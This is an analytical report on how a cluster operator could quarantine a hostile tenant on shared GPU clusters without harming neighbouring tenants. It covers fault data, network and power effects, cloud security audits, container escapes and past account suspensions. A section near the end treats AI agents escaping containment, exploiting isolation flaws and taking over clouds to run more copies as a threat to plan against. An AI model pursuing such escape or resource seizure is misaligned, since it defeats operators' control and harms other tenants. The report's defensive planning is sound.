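On the ten nodes that A and C share, the greater danger is a memory error that the GPU cannot contain, because the operator then has to stop both tenants' work on that chip. The 80 shared GPUs would have one such error about every 15 months at the A100 rate in the table, or about every two months at the H100 rate. The H100 rate is probably too high. Containment failed after only 8% of the H100s' 24 uncorrectable memory errors, or about two, so most of the 19 messages may be repeats. Two incidents would imply one every 18 months. Such an error is unlikely to happen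 by accident during an hour-long quarantine, but a hostile tenant might try to cause one.

Repairs can also affect neighbours. To repair a GPU, Delta's staff usually stop sending new jobs to its node, wait for the running ones to finish and then reboot. They reset the whole node even when only one GPU is at fault, because this keeps the node's software consistent, according to an earlier version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025). The process can take up to 48 hours. An operator's routine may therefore take all eight GPUs out of service even if the vendor supports resetting just one.

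The earlier version also lists eight outages that affected all of Delta over 855 days. Networks caused three, the file system two, maintenance two and a tornado one, and none came from a GPU error. Problems that reached every user thus tended to start in shared networks and storage, which an operator has to reconfigure when it disconnects A.

### Newer GPUs and rack-scale systems

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a newer cluster in which 63 nodes with 504 B200 GPUs trained a large language model. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, including five NVLink errors, the largest category with an identified cause. NVLink errors therefore still occur on newer chips, despite the clean record of Delta's H100s. The cluster mostly served one training project, so these failures can't be used to estimate how often a fault harms another customer.

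It reports a median downtime after a failure of 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours with manual ones. If a mistake during A's quarantine crashed a job running on all 240 of B's accelerators, B would lose 456 accelerator-hours in a 1.9-hour stoppage, even if the mistake lasted only a few seconds.

The operators also found a storage bottleneck that appeared with about 60 nodes but not in tests with two to four. An operator that rehearses a quarantine on a few spare machines could miss a problem that appears only when it quarantines all 60 of A's nodes.

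There is less evidence on NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, and there appears to be no published field study of how faults spread in them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the NVLink faults in a large model's training run to failed NVSwitches. If tenants A and B shared a rack, such a failure might affect both, even if the operator had put them in separate partitions.

The same report describes network-card failures that made jobs hang instead of crash. A hung job can still appear as running, so after quarantining A, an operator should check that B's jobs are making progress.

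### How much jobs slow each other on a shared network

Two jobs that send data over the same link compete for its capacity. Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, measured this effect on six systems, including four European supercomputers and an NVL72 rack. Their test program sends the messages that real training would send but replaces the arithmetic with timed pauses. They define slowdown as

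σ = (speed when running alone) / (speed alongside other jobs),

so σ = 1 means no effect and σ = 1.15 is a 15% slowdown.

In the NVL72 rack, slowdowns stayed below 1.5%, with rare exceptions of up to 4%. Tenants who share such a rack should therefore barely notice each other's ordinary traffic. The experiment did not test what happens when an operator changes the rack's partitions.

On the supercomputers, the effect depended on where the scheduler placed each job. On JUPITER, in Germany, jobs whose GPUs all connected to one switch generally slowed by no more than 15%, while jobs spread across distant switches sometimes slowed much more. On Leonardo, in Italy, jobs with about 1,000 GPUs slowed by an average of 65% when the scheduler scattered them over more than ten large groups of switches. The same kind of job showed no such slowdown when it stayed within three groups.

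A few small jobs ran many times slower, including one on Leonardo that ran 106 times slower. Raffi and colleagues attribute much of this variation to unstable communication software, since it also occurred in jobs that stayed under one switch. Their test program may also exaggerate the effect of congestion. In one comparison, a real training program took about 2.5 times as long as the test program, so real jobs probably spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

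Two other papers give very different figures for large shared networks. In *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025), three jobs with thousands of GPUs each exchanged data constantly, and none lost more than 5% of its bandwidth. *MonkeyTree* (2026) reports an average slowdown of 26% on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, despite scheduling meant to reduce congestion. That cluster had 4:1 oversubscription, so the servers below a switch could together send four times as much data as its upward links could carry. The paper also cites Alibaba's finding that congestion slowed up to 36.1% of jobs.

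| Setting | Effect on a job | Control |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 rack | Usually under 1.5% slower | None needed for ordinary traffic |
| JUPITER, 224-GPU job spread over several groups | 15% slower on average | Keeping four nodes together under each switch cut this to 5% |
| Leonardo, jobs of about 1,000 GPUs | 65% slower on average across more than ten groups | Staying within three groups avoided the slowdown |
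| Three jobs with thousands of GPUs each | Up to 5% less bandwidth | None tested |
| 1,024 GPUs with 4:1 oversubscription | 26% slower on average | *MonkeyTree* proposes moving jobs so that fewer share a rack |

An operator can also carry different kinds of traffic on separate equipment. Lablup's cluster has physically separate networks for training, storage and management, so a burst of file traffic cannot delay messages between GPUs.

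All these experiments measure the harm from a neighbour that is running. Once the operator stops A, A's traffic disappears and B should run at least as fast as before. The risk to B comes while the operator is removing 480 ports from an InfiniBand partition or rewriting the rules on 60 DPUs. None of the experiments timed B's work during such a change.

Storage traffic could rise briefly if the operator lets A save its work before the stop or restart afterwards. On Lablup's cluster, saves used an average of 16% of the storage system's maximum write speed, or about 40 gigabytes per second. Restarts used 21.5% of its maximum read speed, or about 150 gigabytes per second. That leaves most of the capacity for B, but requests queued during these bursts, so an operator should avoid reconnecting A while B is saving.

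### The drop in power when a large job stops

Tenants also share a power supply. In large training runs, the GPUs all calculate at the same time, then all exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) includes power readings from such a run on H100 servers. A GPU can use close to its maximum power while calculating and close to its idle power while communicating. *EasyRider* (2026) puts this drop at about 80% for an H100 and describes it as nearly instantaneous. When a job ends, all its GPUs go idle together, as NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* illustrates, and their power use stays low.

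A sudden fall in power use matters because an electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. According to NVIDIA, the fall leaves generators with excess energy, and nearby customers may notice changes in voltage. Choukse and colleagues write that a utility may limit how many megawatts a site can shed per second, and may fine a site whose power use departs too far from its plan.

The size of the power drop depends on how the operator stops the tenant. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that engineers settled on a limit of 1,020 watts for each GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 racks. At that limit, the 480 GPUs on A's whole nodes use about 0.49 megawatts. Ending A's job but leaving the servers on reduces that by about 80%. Shutting off the servers' power also stops their processors, memory and fans. Choukse and colleagues report that GPUs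 account for more than half of a GB200 server's power, so the total drop should then be less than twice the GPUs' 0.49 megawatts.

| How the work stops | 480 accelerators | 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Job ends, servers stay on | 0.39 MW | 82 MW |
| GPUs lose all power | 0.49 MW | 102 MW |
| Whole servers lose power | Up to 0.98 MW | Up to 204 MW |

These estimates are rough because they apply a percentage from H100s to a power limit from GB200s, assume every GPU is at its limit and leave out cooling.

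Stopping A should not trouble the grid. If A is training a model, its power use may already fall by about 0.4 megawatts every time its GPUs exchange results. For a job with 100,000 GPUs, such regular swings are also some evidence that the grid can handle a stop. They are weaker evidence if the operator cuts the servers' power, because that drop is much larger than the regular swings. If the site normally smooths those swings, its utility may never have had to handle a full drop.

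When a job stops, NVIDIA's GB200 GPU can keep drawing a set minimum amount of power for a while and then reduce it at a set rate. Choukse and colleagues tested this with an artificial workload that switched between high and low power, and the GPUs ramped down as intended. The cloud provider can program these settings without going through the tenant's operating system.

The feature can work only while the GPU has electricity, so a "ForceOff" command would presumably bypass it. When quarantining a very large tenant, an operator would do better to end the jobs first, let the GPUs ramp down and then switch off the servers in batches. On bare metal, the operator cannot end the jobs itself, but it could cut the backend network to stall the GPUs if leaving the servers on a little longer is acceptable. If the utility allowed a reduction of one megawatt per second, the operator could switch off A's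 nodes in about a second, but might need almost three and a half minutes for 100,000 accelerators.

Vendors disagree about how long the smoothing feature lasts. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts its life at one to two years, depending on use, and calls it impractical in the long term. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable for a GPU that typically serves five years. They disagree about constant use during training, and an operator that used the feature only for emergency stops would wear it out much more slowly.

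Oracle instead runs extra calculations on the GPUs whenever their power use dips. Choukse and colleagues built a similar system but warn that it often needs the customer's cooperation, which makes it a poor choice for a hostile tenant. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that spreads an 80% drop in power use over tens of seconds. It works without the tenant's cooperation, but Choukse and colleagues doubt that buying enough energy storage to cover a complete shutdown is worthwhile, since shutdowns are rare.

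None of these studies measured whether a sudden stop disturbed other customers' servers in the same building.

### How well accidents predict a deliberate stop

Accidental node failures are good evidence of what happens when an operator switches off whole nodes, because a failure and a shutdown of tenant A's node look much the same to tenant B. Delta's GPU nodes failed often, but no GPU error ever brought down the system. Large jobs can also survive losing some of their own machines. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs in which hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, but the job still spent 95% to 97% of its time training.

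Fault records probably overstate the risk to C if the operator stops A's programs on a shared node in an orderly way and removes A's MIG instances, as long as A does not resist. An NVLink error often reflects a faulty chip or connector, whereas ending a program through the driver breaks nothing.

Measurements of hardware faults are a poor guide to the rest of the quarantine. Hardware faults usually affect one or a few machines, while the operator would stop 60 within seconds and change several networks at about the same time. The measurements also don't show what would happen if a hurried employee selected the wrong tenant from a list, or if tenant A tried to crash its neighbours.

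Some deliberate tests come closer to measuring these effects. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes work by the software company Emerald AI with Nebius, National Grid and others, in which an AI data centre reduced its power use on demand while preserving its priority workloads. This supports the idea that an operator can hold back some jobs and spare others. But the aim was to save power, and the operator did not have to cut a tenant's network connections or deal with a tenant that resisted. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a systematic way to cause faults deliberately and check whether a cluster recovers. An operator could adapt this method by removing a whole tenant as the fault.

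In a useful trial, the operator would run a steady training job on B's 30 nodes and a smaller one on C's share of the last ten, and record how long every step takes. The operator would then quarantine a stand-in for A, running on the full 60 nodes, at random times and calculate σ for B and C during each change. If n independent attempts all left B and C unharmed, the operator could be 95% confident that the true rate of harm was below about 3/n, so showing a rate below 5% would take 60 attempts without harm. The operator should also time B and C while leaving A alone, because Raffi and colleagues' results show that a job can slow sharply for reasons unrelated to its neighbours.

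## Security tests of running GPU clouds

A quarantine of tenant A depends on barriers that should already separate A from its neighbours. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested those barriers on 32 clusters at 25 providers while preparing its ClusterMAX ratings of GPU clouds. Nanos and colleagues started with routine checks for outdated software, then did full security audits. They found several ways for one tenant to see into another's part of a cluster, and one way to run programs there. They did not try to stop or disconnect a tenant, so their results can't show how fast a quarantine works or whether it disturbs the neighbours.

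The testers compared each cluster's software with the minimum safe versions that vendors publish, looked for wrong settings, and tried to exploit only publicly known flaws, some of them more than three years old. To demonstrate a complete attack on another tenant, they had the provider set up a second tenant as the target. They told every provider what they had found and allowed 90 days for fixes.

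### Open networks and wrong keys

Some providers let tenants reach the management network and the BMCs on it. Others had no virtual networks separating tenants on the frontend, or ran storage servers that did not properly check who could open which volume. Each gap let the testers see information about other tenants. The testers don't say how many providers had each problem, or whether they could have used an exposed BMC to cut another tenant's power.

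The testers describe two faults on InfiniBand backends in more detail. One provider had created a new partition but left the default partition active, and had also set the SA_Key incorrectly. A standard query returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of which revealed other customers' names. The testers stopped there and told the provider to remove the default partition key and change the SA_Key.

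The 532 visible endpoints probably come from an earlier test, not from the 32 clusters tested in 2026. In April 2026, the provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a published sentence about the endpoints, and said that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence but corrected the date of the test to November 2025.

At the other provider, the testers rented four nodes but could find 80. Their nodes were correctly full members of their own partition, but they were also full members of the default partition, which contained every node on the network. The provider had set no M_Key, the key that protects devices' settings. The wrong settings also kept a basic connection test from working between the testers' own four nodes.

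The provider said it had not finished commissioning the cluster and had rushed to hand over the machines, so its older clusters may have been in better order. But providers are short of capacity, and one that rushes a cluster to a reviewer may do the same for a paying customer.

Nanos and colleagues do not report reading any data over InfiniBand, which would be more serious than finding a node on the network. The second fault would still undermine a quarantine, because A's nodes could keep communicating through the default partition. NVIDIA says its automated security profiles cut the time needed to set up these keys from hours or days to minutes and then keep checking the result. The profiles should make such mistakes rarer, but none of the published tests covers a cluster that uses them.

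### A shared password and a reachable DPU

One provider gave the testers a monitoring dashboard that showed their own four nodes and, by mistake, somebody else's machine. They reported this, then found that the dashboard got its data from a central database using a credential that could read every tenant's logs and measurements, so only the dashboard's display kept customers' data separate.

That credential let the testers see how busy each tenant's GPUs were, what its projects and programs were called, how full its storage was and how many requests its models were answering. One of these tenants was the national intelligence agency. Nanos and colleagues say they reported its exposure immediately, and the provider fixed it within a week.

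An operator that quarantined A on such a system might block A's logins but forget to revoke the monitoring credential. Anyone at A who had copied the credential could then keep watching the other tenants from outside the cluster for as long as it remained valid and the database was reachable.

Nanos and colleagues also checked whether a server could reach its DPU through the private link that the DPU's default mode leaves open. They checked only a handful of providers and found the link on at least one host. They don't report using it to change the DPU's rules. An inspector can repeat the check from inside a rented server without the provider's help.

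### Running programs on another tenant's machines

The most serious case involved vCluster, open-source software that gives each tenant what looks like its own Kubernetes cluster. One provider had used it in a mode that places different tenants' containers on the same servers. The testers, with only a tenant's access, could see details of the physical servers and the names other tenants had given to parts of their work.

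The testers then found three more problems. All the software on the cluster was at least two years out of date, the provider had not properly enforced the network policy that should block traffic between tenants by default, and the kubelet on every node was reachable from the public internet. Together, these problems gave the testers three possible routes to another tenant's passwords and programs. They built a working attack for one route in an afternoon and used it to run their own code in the second tenant.

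Another tenant on the cluster was a well-known company that sold access to open models, partly through the marketplace OpenRouter. Nanos and colleagues write that any tenant could have read the prompts of that company's customers. An attacker might also have changed the models' answers. Some customers connect these models to coding agents that run commands without asking for approval, so a false answer could have let the attacker break into a customer's own computer.

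The provider took a few months and several reminders to fix this, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its instructions. The provider had clearly not met NVIDIA's requirements for cloud platforms, which include "hard physical or logical isolation" and separate control planes.

The company behind vCluster agrees with most of this account. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) says the provider used a mode called Shared Nodes, although the documentation says to use Private Nodes for customers who need strong isolation. Shared Nodes gives each tenant its own control plane, but it doesn't stop a program from escaping its container on a server that two tenants share. vCluster says it designed the software in 2021 for departments within large companies.

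The defence is fair, but vCluster sells products for building the stronger arrangement, and it has been less careful in other marketing material, where it told providers that building on its software would leave them with ClusterMAX's "hardest security criterion already met". The provider in this case had also built on vCluster, so a regulator who asked only which product an operator used would not have learned whether the tenants were separate.

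Each of these faults would weaken a quarantine in a different way.

| Fault | Providers affected | How it could undermine a quarantine of A |
|---|---|---|
| Management network open to tenants | No count given | A could attack the BMCs that the operator needs for cutting the power |
| Nodes left in the default InfiniBand partition | Two described, one apparently from 2025 | A's nodes could communicate after losing their own partition |
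| Credential that reads every tenant's monitoring data | One described | A could keep watching other tenants after losing its logins |
| DPU reachable from the server | At least one, from a handful checked | A could try to change the rules that confine it |
| Shared Kubernetes servers with outdated software | One described | A's programs could be running in B's or C's part of the cluster |

The last row is the hardest to deal with because the operator can switch off every machine listed under A's name without stopping a program that A has placed on someone else's machine.

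### Escapes from containers

A flaw in shared software can also break the isolation between tenants, even when the operator has configured the cluster correctly. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, is an attractive target because most GPU clouds use it and parts of it run with full privileges on the host.

Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, was investigating whether a shared GPU might expose other customers' models and prompts when its researchers noticed that the toolkit offered an easier way in. They pursued that instead of the GPU itself. Attackers would probably make the same choice, because the hardware channels measured in laboratories leak thousands of bits per second, while someone who takes over the host can copy another customer's files at network speed.

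The flaw Wiz found in 2024 let a malicious container take over its host. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025), presented at the Black Hat security conference, described an escape from a container to the underlying node at DigitalOcean, a cloud provider. Wiz had also found escapes at Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers, and says these flaws gave access to sensitive customer data. The researchers worked with both companies and NVIDIA on repairs. Wiz withheld the technical details for an extended period so that cloud providers could install the fix.

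NVIDIA released that fix in September 2024, but it was incomplete. The security company Trend Micro examined it the following month and found that attackers might still be able to escape a container. An operator that had updated promptly could therefore have wrongly believed it was safe.

In 2025, the researchers found another way to escape a container. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that gave a container full control of its host. The Hacker News quotes NVIDIA's warning that an attacker could also tamper with data or disrupt the service. Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May, and NVIDIA published a fix 59 days later, on 15 July. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) dates the report to 5 June, which would make the gap 40 days.

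Installing the fix on running clouds took much longer. Nanos and colleagues could still exploit the same flaw at multiple providers between April and July 2026, at least nine months after the fix. They say only a handful of the neoclouds they tested track security bulletins automatically. Most others install updates on a fixed schedule, monthly or slower. One low-rated provider failed all four version checks that SemiAnalysis published for it. Its version of Docker, a program for running containers, had a flaw that could give a malicious container control of the host.

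### What a virtual machine added

Those providers ran each container inside a virtual machine, so the escape gave the testers full control of the virtual machine but not of the physical server. To reach another tenant on that server, they would have needed a second flaw, in the hypervisor or its settings.

Nanos and colleagues call this a good example of layered security, and conclude that platforms with a virtual machine around every container are much safer than those that rely on containers alone. Wiz similarly advises operators to assume that a container will fail and to put at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, behind it.

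The test is weaker evidence than it may seem because the testers stopped once they controlled the virtual machine and did not try to break out of it. Their opening summary mentions escapes from virtual machines on shared servers, but they give no details of any. They also list virtual machines on shared hardware with no other barrier as an example of bad design, though a less serious one than containers.

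This still makes a large practical difference for the ten nodes that A and C share. If they run in containers on a shared kernel, one outdated component could give A control of the whole server, including C's programs and the tools the operator would use to remove A. If they run in separate virtual machines, the same flaw would give A control of a virtual machine that the operator can pause from outside.

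### How much weight the tests can bear

The 25 providers are mostly unnamed, and Nanos and colleagues rarely say how many had a given fault. If exactly one of the 25 was open to the takeover, and the 25 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all providers open to it would run from about 0.1% to 20%. But the sample wasn't random. The providers had handed over clusters for a public review, which gave them a reason to prepare carefully, although some evidently didn't.

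SemiAnalysis has commercial interests in the industry it rates. It sells market research on GPU clouds, and its notice on the ratings invites licensing inquiries. Its founder, Dylan Patel, has a personal investment in Fluidstack, one of the rated providers, according to *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave* (Scott, 2026). The firm also has an incentive to make its findings dramatic, since frightening articles attract subscribers. However, the first ClusterMAX report (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states that payments from clients have no connection to the ratings, and there is no sign that providers pay to be rated.

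The individual faults are more credible than the general verdict that most neoclouds are bad at security. vCluster confirms the main facts of the takeover, even though the story embarrassed a user of its product. The public evidence for the other repairs comes mostly from SemiAnalysis. The firm says that itiether checked each repair itself or received written confirmation of it, and that no provider missed the 90-day limit. A written confirmation is only the provider's own statement. Nanos and colleagues add that some providers were slow or confrontational, and that the team then warned those providers' customers and investors.

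SemiAnalysis published the full ratings in September. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers and gave medals to 19. Another 15 received a "Participation Ribbon" for doing the bare minimum. Nebius joined CoreWeave in the top tier, Platinum, while Crusoe dropped to Bronze.

SemiAnalysis has described ClusterMAX as a relative system that compares providers with their peers on ten criteria, including security, price and availability. A provider could therefore earn a medal by being better than its rivals and still be open to attack, or lose one for reasons unrelated to isolation.

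The reliability tests come a little closer to a quarantine because SemiAnalysis caused faults on purpose. Scott reports that when the testers triggered a fault in a Nebius rack, the provider's system detected it instantly and returned the affected server to service in 8 hours and 40 minutes, with no human involved. Other racks of the same type needed manual work. Nebius can evidently handle one faulty server automatically, which would be useful in a quarantine. But the test did not involve a workload that resists isolation, and it covered one server, compared with A's 60.

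### Neoclouds and hyperscalers

The tests do not give a regulator grounds to treat hyperscalers as safe and neoclouds as unsafe. Both Platinum providers are neoclouds. Google Cloud and Oracle are in the Gold tier below them, and *ClusterMAX 3.0* moved Microsoft Azure from Gold to Silver. Because the tiers combine ten criteria, they don't show which kind of company isolates tenants better.

According to the August article, Azure passed all four checks that the low-rated provider failed, which covered CUDA (NVIDIA's programming software), two container programs and network card firmware. However, in the environments that SemiAnalysis tested, Azure's NVIDIA driver was older than the recommended minimum. An old driver is a weakness, but nobody reported using it to reach another Azure customer. The mixed result suggests that an inspector should check each service an operator offers instead of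 approving the whole company.

Hyperscalers invite more outside scrutiny than neoclouds. Nanos and colleagues write that AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle all publish rules for researchers reporting flaws, and that Azure and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious ones. Together is the only neocloud they know of with a paid programme. Oracle has also published a detailed account of its InfiniBand controls. More scrutiny should help hyperscalers find and fix more flaws, but it doesn't measure how many remain. Wiz's earlier research on isolation included work on Azure, IBM and Alibaba Cloud.

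Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, wrote in November 2026 that some "top" neoclouds "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms" (Prior, 2026, *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*). He found only one provider secure enough for customers' work, probably Nebius, since Databricks is a Nebius customer. His claim agrees with SemiAnalysis's findings, but he made it in a social media post without naming the failing providers or describing any tests.

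An operator can replace a weak design, as CoreWeave did. vCluster says CoreWeave's earlier platform also used Shared Nodes, and SemiAnalysis criticised that platform in March 2025 because a container escape could have let one tenant reach another. CoreWeave had already begun building its own Kubernetes service, which took years and a large team. A smaller operator that discovers the same weakness in an emergency cannot rebuild its platform in time.

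Companies that sell access to models have also had breaches. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) list recent ones at Lightning AI and at Fireworks, where the breach affected its customers Cursor, Notion and Uber. They don't say which barrier failed, so the breaches can't be counted as failures of isolation between tenants, but these cases show how a problem at one provider can reach companies that never rented a GPU from it.

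### Why the operator should expect resistance

In 2026, AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and broke into other organisations' systems. An operator therefore can't judge the danger from a tenant by the honesty of its staff. A's managers might cooperate fully with a quarantine while software on A's nodes tries to get around it, either because intruders control the software or because it is an agent pursuing its task.

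Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has warned that the next agents to escape will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. *ClusterMAX 3.0* reproduces his warning, which is a prediction rather than a finding. If it came true, the agents would want to use the gaps that SemiAnalysis found to reach other tenants' accelerators, which would stay on if the operator switched off only those assigned to tenant A.

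Such an attack may not need exceptional skill. Nanos and colleagues argue that openly available models now make it "trivial" to turn the public description of a flaw into a working attack. But they wrote most of their own code by hand or with the help of open models, several models often refused, and one that usually agreed sometimes produced attacks that did not work. They also found no clear rise in published flaws in the core software they use for testing. Still, a few people with these tools took over another tenant in an afternoon, and software running on A's nodes could work on an attack for weeks.

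The operator should therefore plan as if A's software had been trying to exploit every published flaw since the day A arrived. It should repair known flaws before an emergency, and look for A's programs on other tenants' machines. That search is difficult on B's bare-metal nodes, where the operator may have no login and would have to rely on network records or ask B to search.

Under this assumption, the operator may have to choose between containing A and keeping C running on the ten shared nodes. If both tenants run in containers on one kernel and the operator finds that the toolkit was out of date, A may have controlled those nodes for months. Deleting A's pods would not ensure that A was gone, because A could have hidden a program in the host system or among C's containers. The safe course is to stop C's work as well and rebuild all ten nodes. If A and C had separate virtual machines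 and the hypervisor was up to date, the operator would have a much stronger reason to leave C running.

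## Reports of real customer suspensions

The SemiAnalysis testers never tried to stop a tenant, but cloud providers do so routinely, for example when a customer misses payments, hosts a phishing site or has its account hijacked to mine cryptocurrency. A few of these suspensions have become public, usually because the provider made a mistake or the customer was controversial. Most involved websites and databases rather than training jobs, but they show what can happen when a provider suspends a real customer.

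### Google Cloud's suspension of Railway

Railway turns other companies' code into working websites and services. It has over three million users, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026). Some of their programs run on Railway's own servers and others on AWS and Google Cloud, so Railway is Google's tenant and Railway's users are sub-tenants. *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* (Sharwood, 2026) reports that Railway moved much of its infrastructure off Google Cloud after earlier problems there but still spends at least $10 million a year with Google.

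On 19 May 2026, an automated action by Google Cloud suspended Railway's production account. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in Railway's *Incident Report* that the suspension was a mistake and that the same action affected many other accounts. Railway's dashboard failed, and every program it ran on Google's machines stopped. Railway told Sharwood that the suspension had made its resources invisible, so they seemed to have been deleted.

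Google restored Railway's access to the account at 22:29 UTC, nine minutes after the reported time of the suspension, but the machines stayed off and the disks inaccessible. The first disk came back 40 minutes later and the last after 85 minutes, but the network took more than three hours. Railway then restarted its systems in stages to avoid overloading them. Meanwhile, GitHub began limiting Railway's requests because so many were arriving at once, which blocked some users from logging in. The outage lasted about eight hours.

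Programs on Railway's own hardware and on AWS kept running but also became unreachable. Railway has servers that receive visitors' requests and forward each one to the right program. These servers store a temporary copy of the routes and refresh it from a control plane, which Railway hosted on Google Cloud. When the copies expired, the servers could no longer route requests. At the worst point, nobody could reach any program on Railway in any region.

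Some of the times in Railway's account conflict. Khanduri and De Arkland put the suspension at 22:20, but their timeline shows Railway detecting failures at 22:10 and identifying the suspension as the cause at 22:19. If the suspension caused those first failures, Railway was locked out for at least 19 minutes, not nine. Khanduri and De Arkland also write that the network kept working for an hour on stored routes, although the timeline shows routes starting to expire at 22:35. These differences barely change the length of the outage, but they make the report a poor source on how quickly a suspension takes effect.

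InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* found no public statement from Google explaining the suspension. The closest account of Google's side is from TechRadar, which learned that Google had detected a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and had already warned the affected users. But Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google did not contact individual customers beforehand. Neither Google nor Railway appears to have published messages that would show whether it did.

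In a similar case in 2018, Google switched off a system that monitored hundreds of wind turbines. The Register's *Google Cloud Platform reins in bot-driven account suspensions* (2018) reports that Google then promised to stop automatically suspending certain established customers for suspected fraud, and to give others five days to fix a problem. Google has not explained which rule led to Railway's suspension, so an outsider can't tell whether the promise applied.

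The Railway case is good evidence that a hyperscaler's suspension can stop running machines as well as block logins. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* describes the same effect. The case also shows that a customer can stay down after a suspension is lifted, since Google reversed its decision in minutes but Railway needed hours to recover. A training job like tenant A's could take even longer to resume, because it might have to wait for all 60 of its nodes to return and then repeat any unsaved work.

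The suspension would have been much less complete if Google had been right to stop Railway. Google had no control over the programs Railway ran on other companies' machines. Those programs became unreachable only because of a weakness in Railway's design, which Railway is now removing so that it can survive the loss of any one cloud. The change will protect its customers from another mistaken suspension, but will also make a justified one easier to withstand. A government that wants to stop a tenant with several providers has to reach every provider.

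### Harm to the customers of a suspended customer

None of these accounts describes any harm to Google's other customers from Railway's suspension, so the suspension may have met the non-interference criterion, which protects tenants B and C. But millions of Railway's users lost service even though they had done nothing wrong. InfoQ reports that they couldn't retrieve their database backups because Railway's dashboard and API were down. One business customer made an emergency move to Microsoft Azure.

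A tenant's customers may notice a suspension before the tenant does. SSLMate, which manages security certificates for websites, connects to its customers' Google Cloud accounts. *Google Suspended SSLMate's Cloud Account Again*, a post by the company's founder on agwa.name, reports that an earlier suspension caused errors that appeared only in customers' consoles, so the founder didn't learn of it right away. It adds that Google never explained why the account was suspended.

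A provider can avoid this harm if it can identify the sub-tenant responsible. Google Cloud lets resellers suspend one customer's entitlement without affecting the others. This works because Google keeps a separate record of each customer. Without such a record, the provider has to rely on the tenant to act. Google Cloud tells customers who host other people's content to publish rules, accept complaints and remove prohibited material themselves. That arrangement fails when the tenant is hostile or intruders control its systems.

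Suppose A sells access to AI models that run on its 60 nodes. If A also keeps its login or routing system on those nodes, a quarantine could cut off even customers whose models run at another site, as happened to Railway's customers. The operator could reduce the risk by asking A in advance which outside services depend on the cluster. But A would have a reason to exaggerate, because a long list would make the operator more reluctant to act.

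### The deletion of UniSuper's private cloud

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost much of its computer system in May 2024 because of a mistake at Google. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), staff had left a setting blank when they created a private cloud for UniSuper in early 2023. The software defaulted to a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the year ended. UniSuper got no warning because Google's system notified customers only about deletions they had requested.

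Google says the deletion affected no other customer and none of UniSuper's other private clouds. The incident is therefore an example of a provider removing a large tenant's machines without disturbing other tenants, although the evidence is Google's own statement. UniSuper (2024), in a joint statement with Google, said the deletion affected both of the "geographies" where it kept duplicate systems, but Google later described a single region with two zones.

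The deletion was very hard to reverse. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* reports that some online services for members were about to return after a week-long outage. UniSuper and Google had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications from backups at Google and another provider. An operator that quarantines A should therefore check for any timer that could delete A's machines or data while they are on hold. Google, for example, marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months.

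### When Cloudflare disabled the wrong service

An action aimed at one customer can stop service for every customer, as happened at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, on 6 February 2025. Cloudflare (2025) explains that an employee was responding to a complaint about a phishing site hosted on R2, the company's storage service. Instead of disabling the site, the employee disabled the gateway that handles every customer's requests to R2. Cloudflare's software allowed this because it didn't recognise the gateway's account as one of its own.

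All requests to R2 failed for 59 minutes. Engineers took half an hour to find the cause, then discovered that their usual tool for turning the service back on depended on R2, so they had to call in another team with deeper access. Customers lost no stored files, but some lost part of their activity logs.

This is the clearest case of collateral disruption among the public reports, and it did not involve shared chips or partitions. The operator of A's cluster could make the same mistake by selecting the shared storage system or B's network from a list. Cloudflare responded by blocking such actions against its internal accounts, and it planned to require a second person's approval for unusual ones. An operator could adopt both measures, though waiting for approval would slow an urgent quarantine. It should also make sure the tools for reversing a quarantine don't run on anything the quarantine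 might switch off.

### Two deliberate decisions to cut off a customer

AWS deliberately suspended Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, whereas Google and Cloudflare acted by mistake or on routine complaints. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) recounts that AWS objected to posts encouraging violence. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. the next day. Parler went offline that night.

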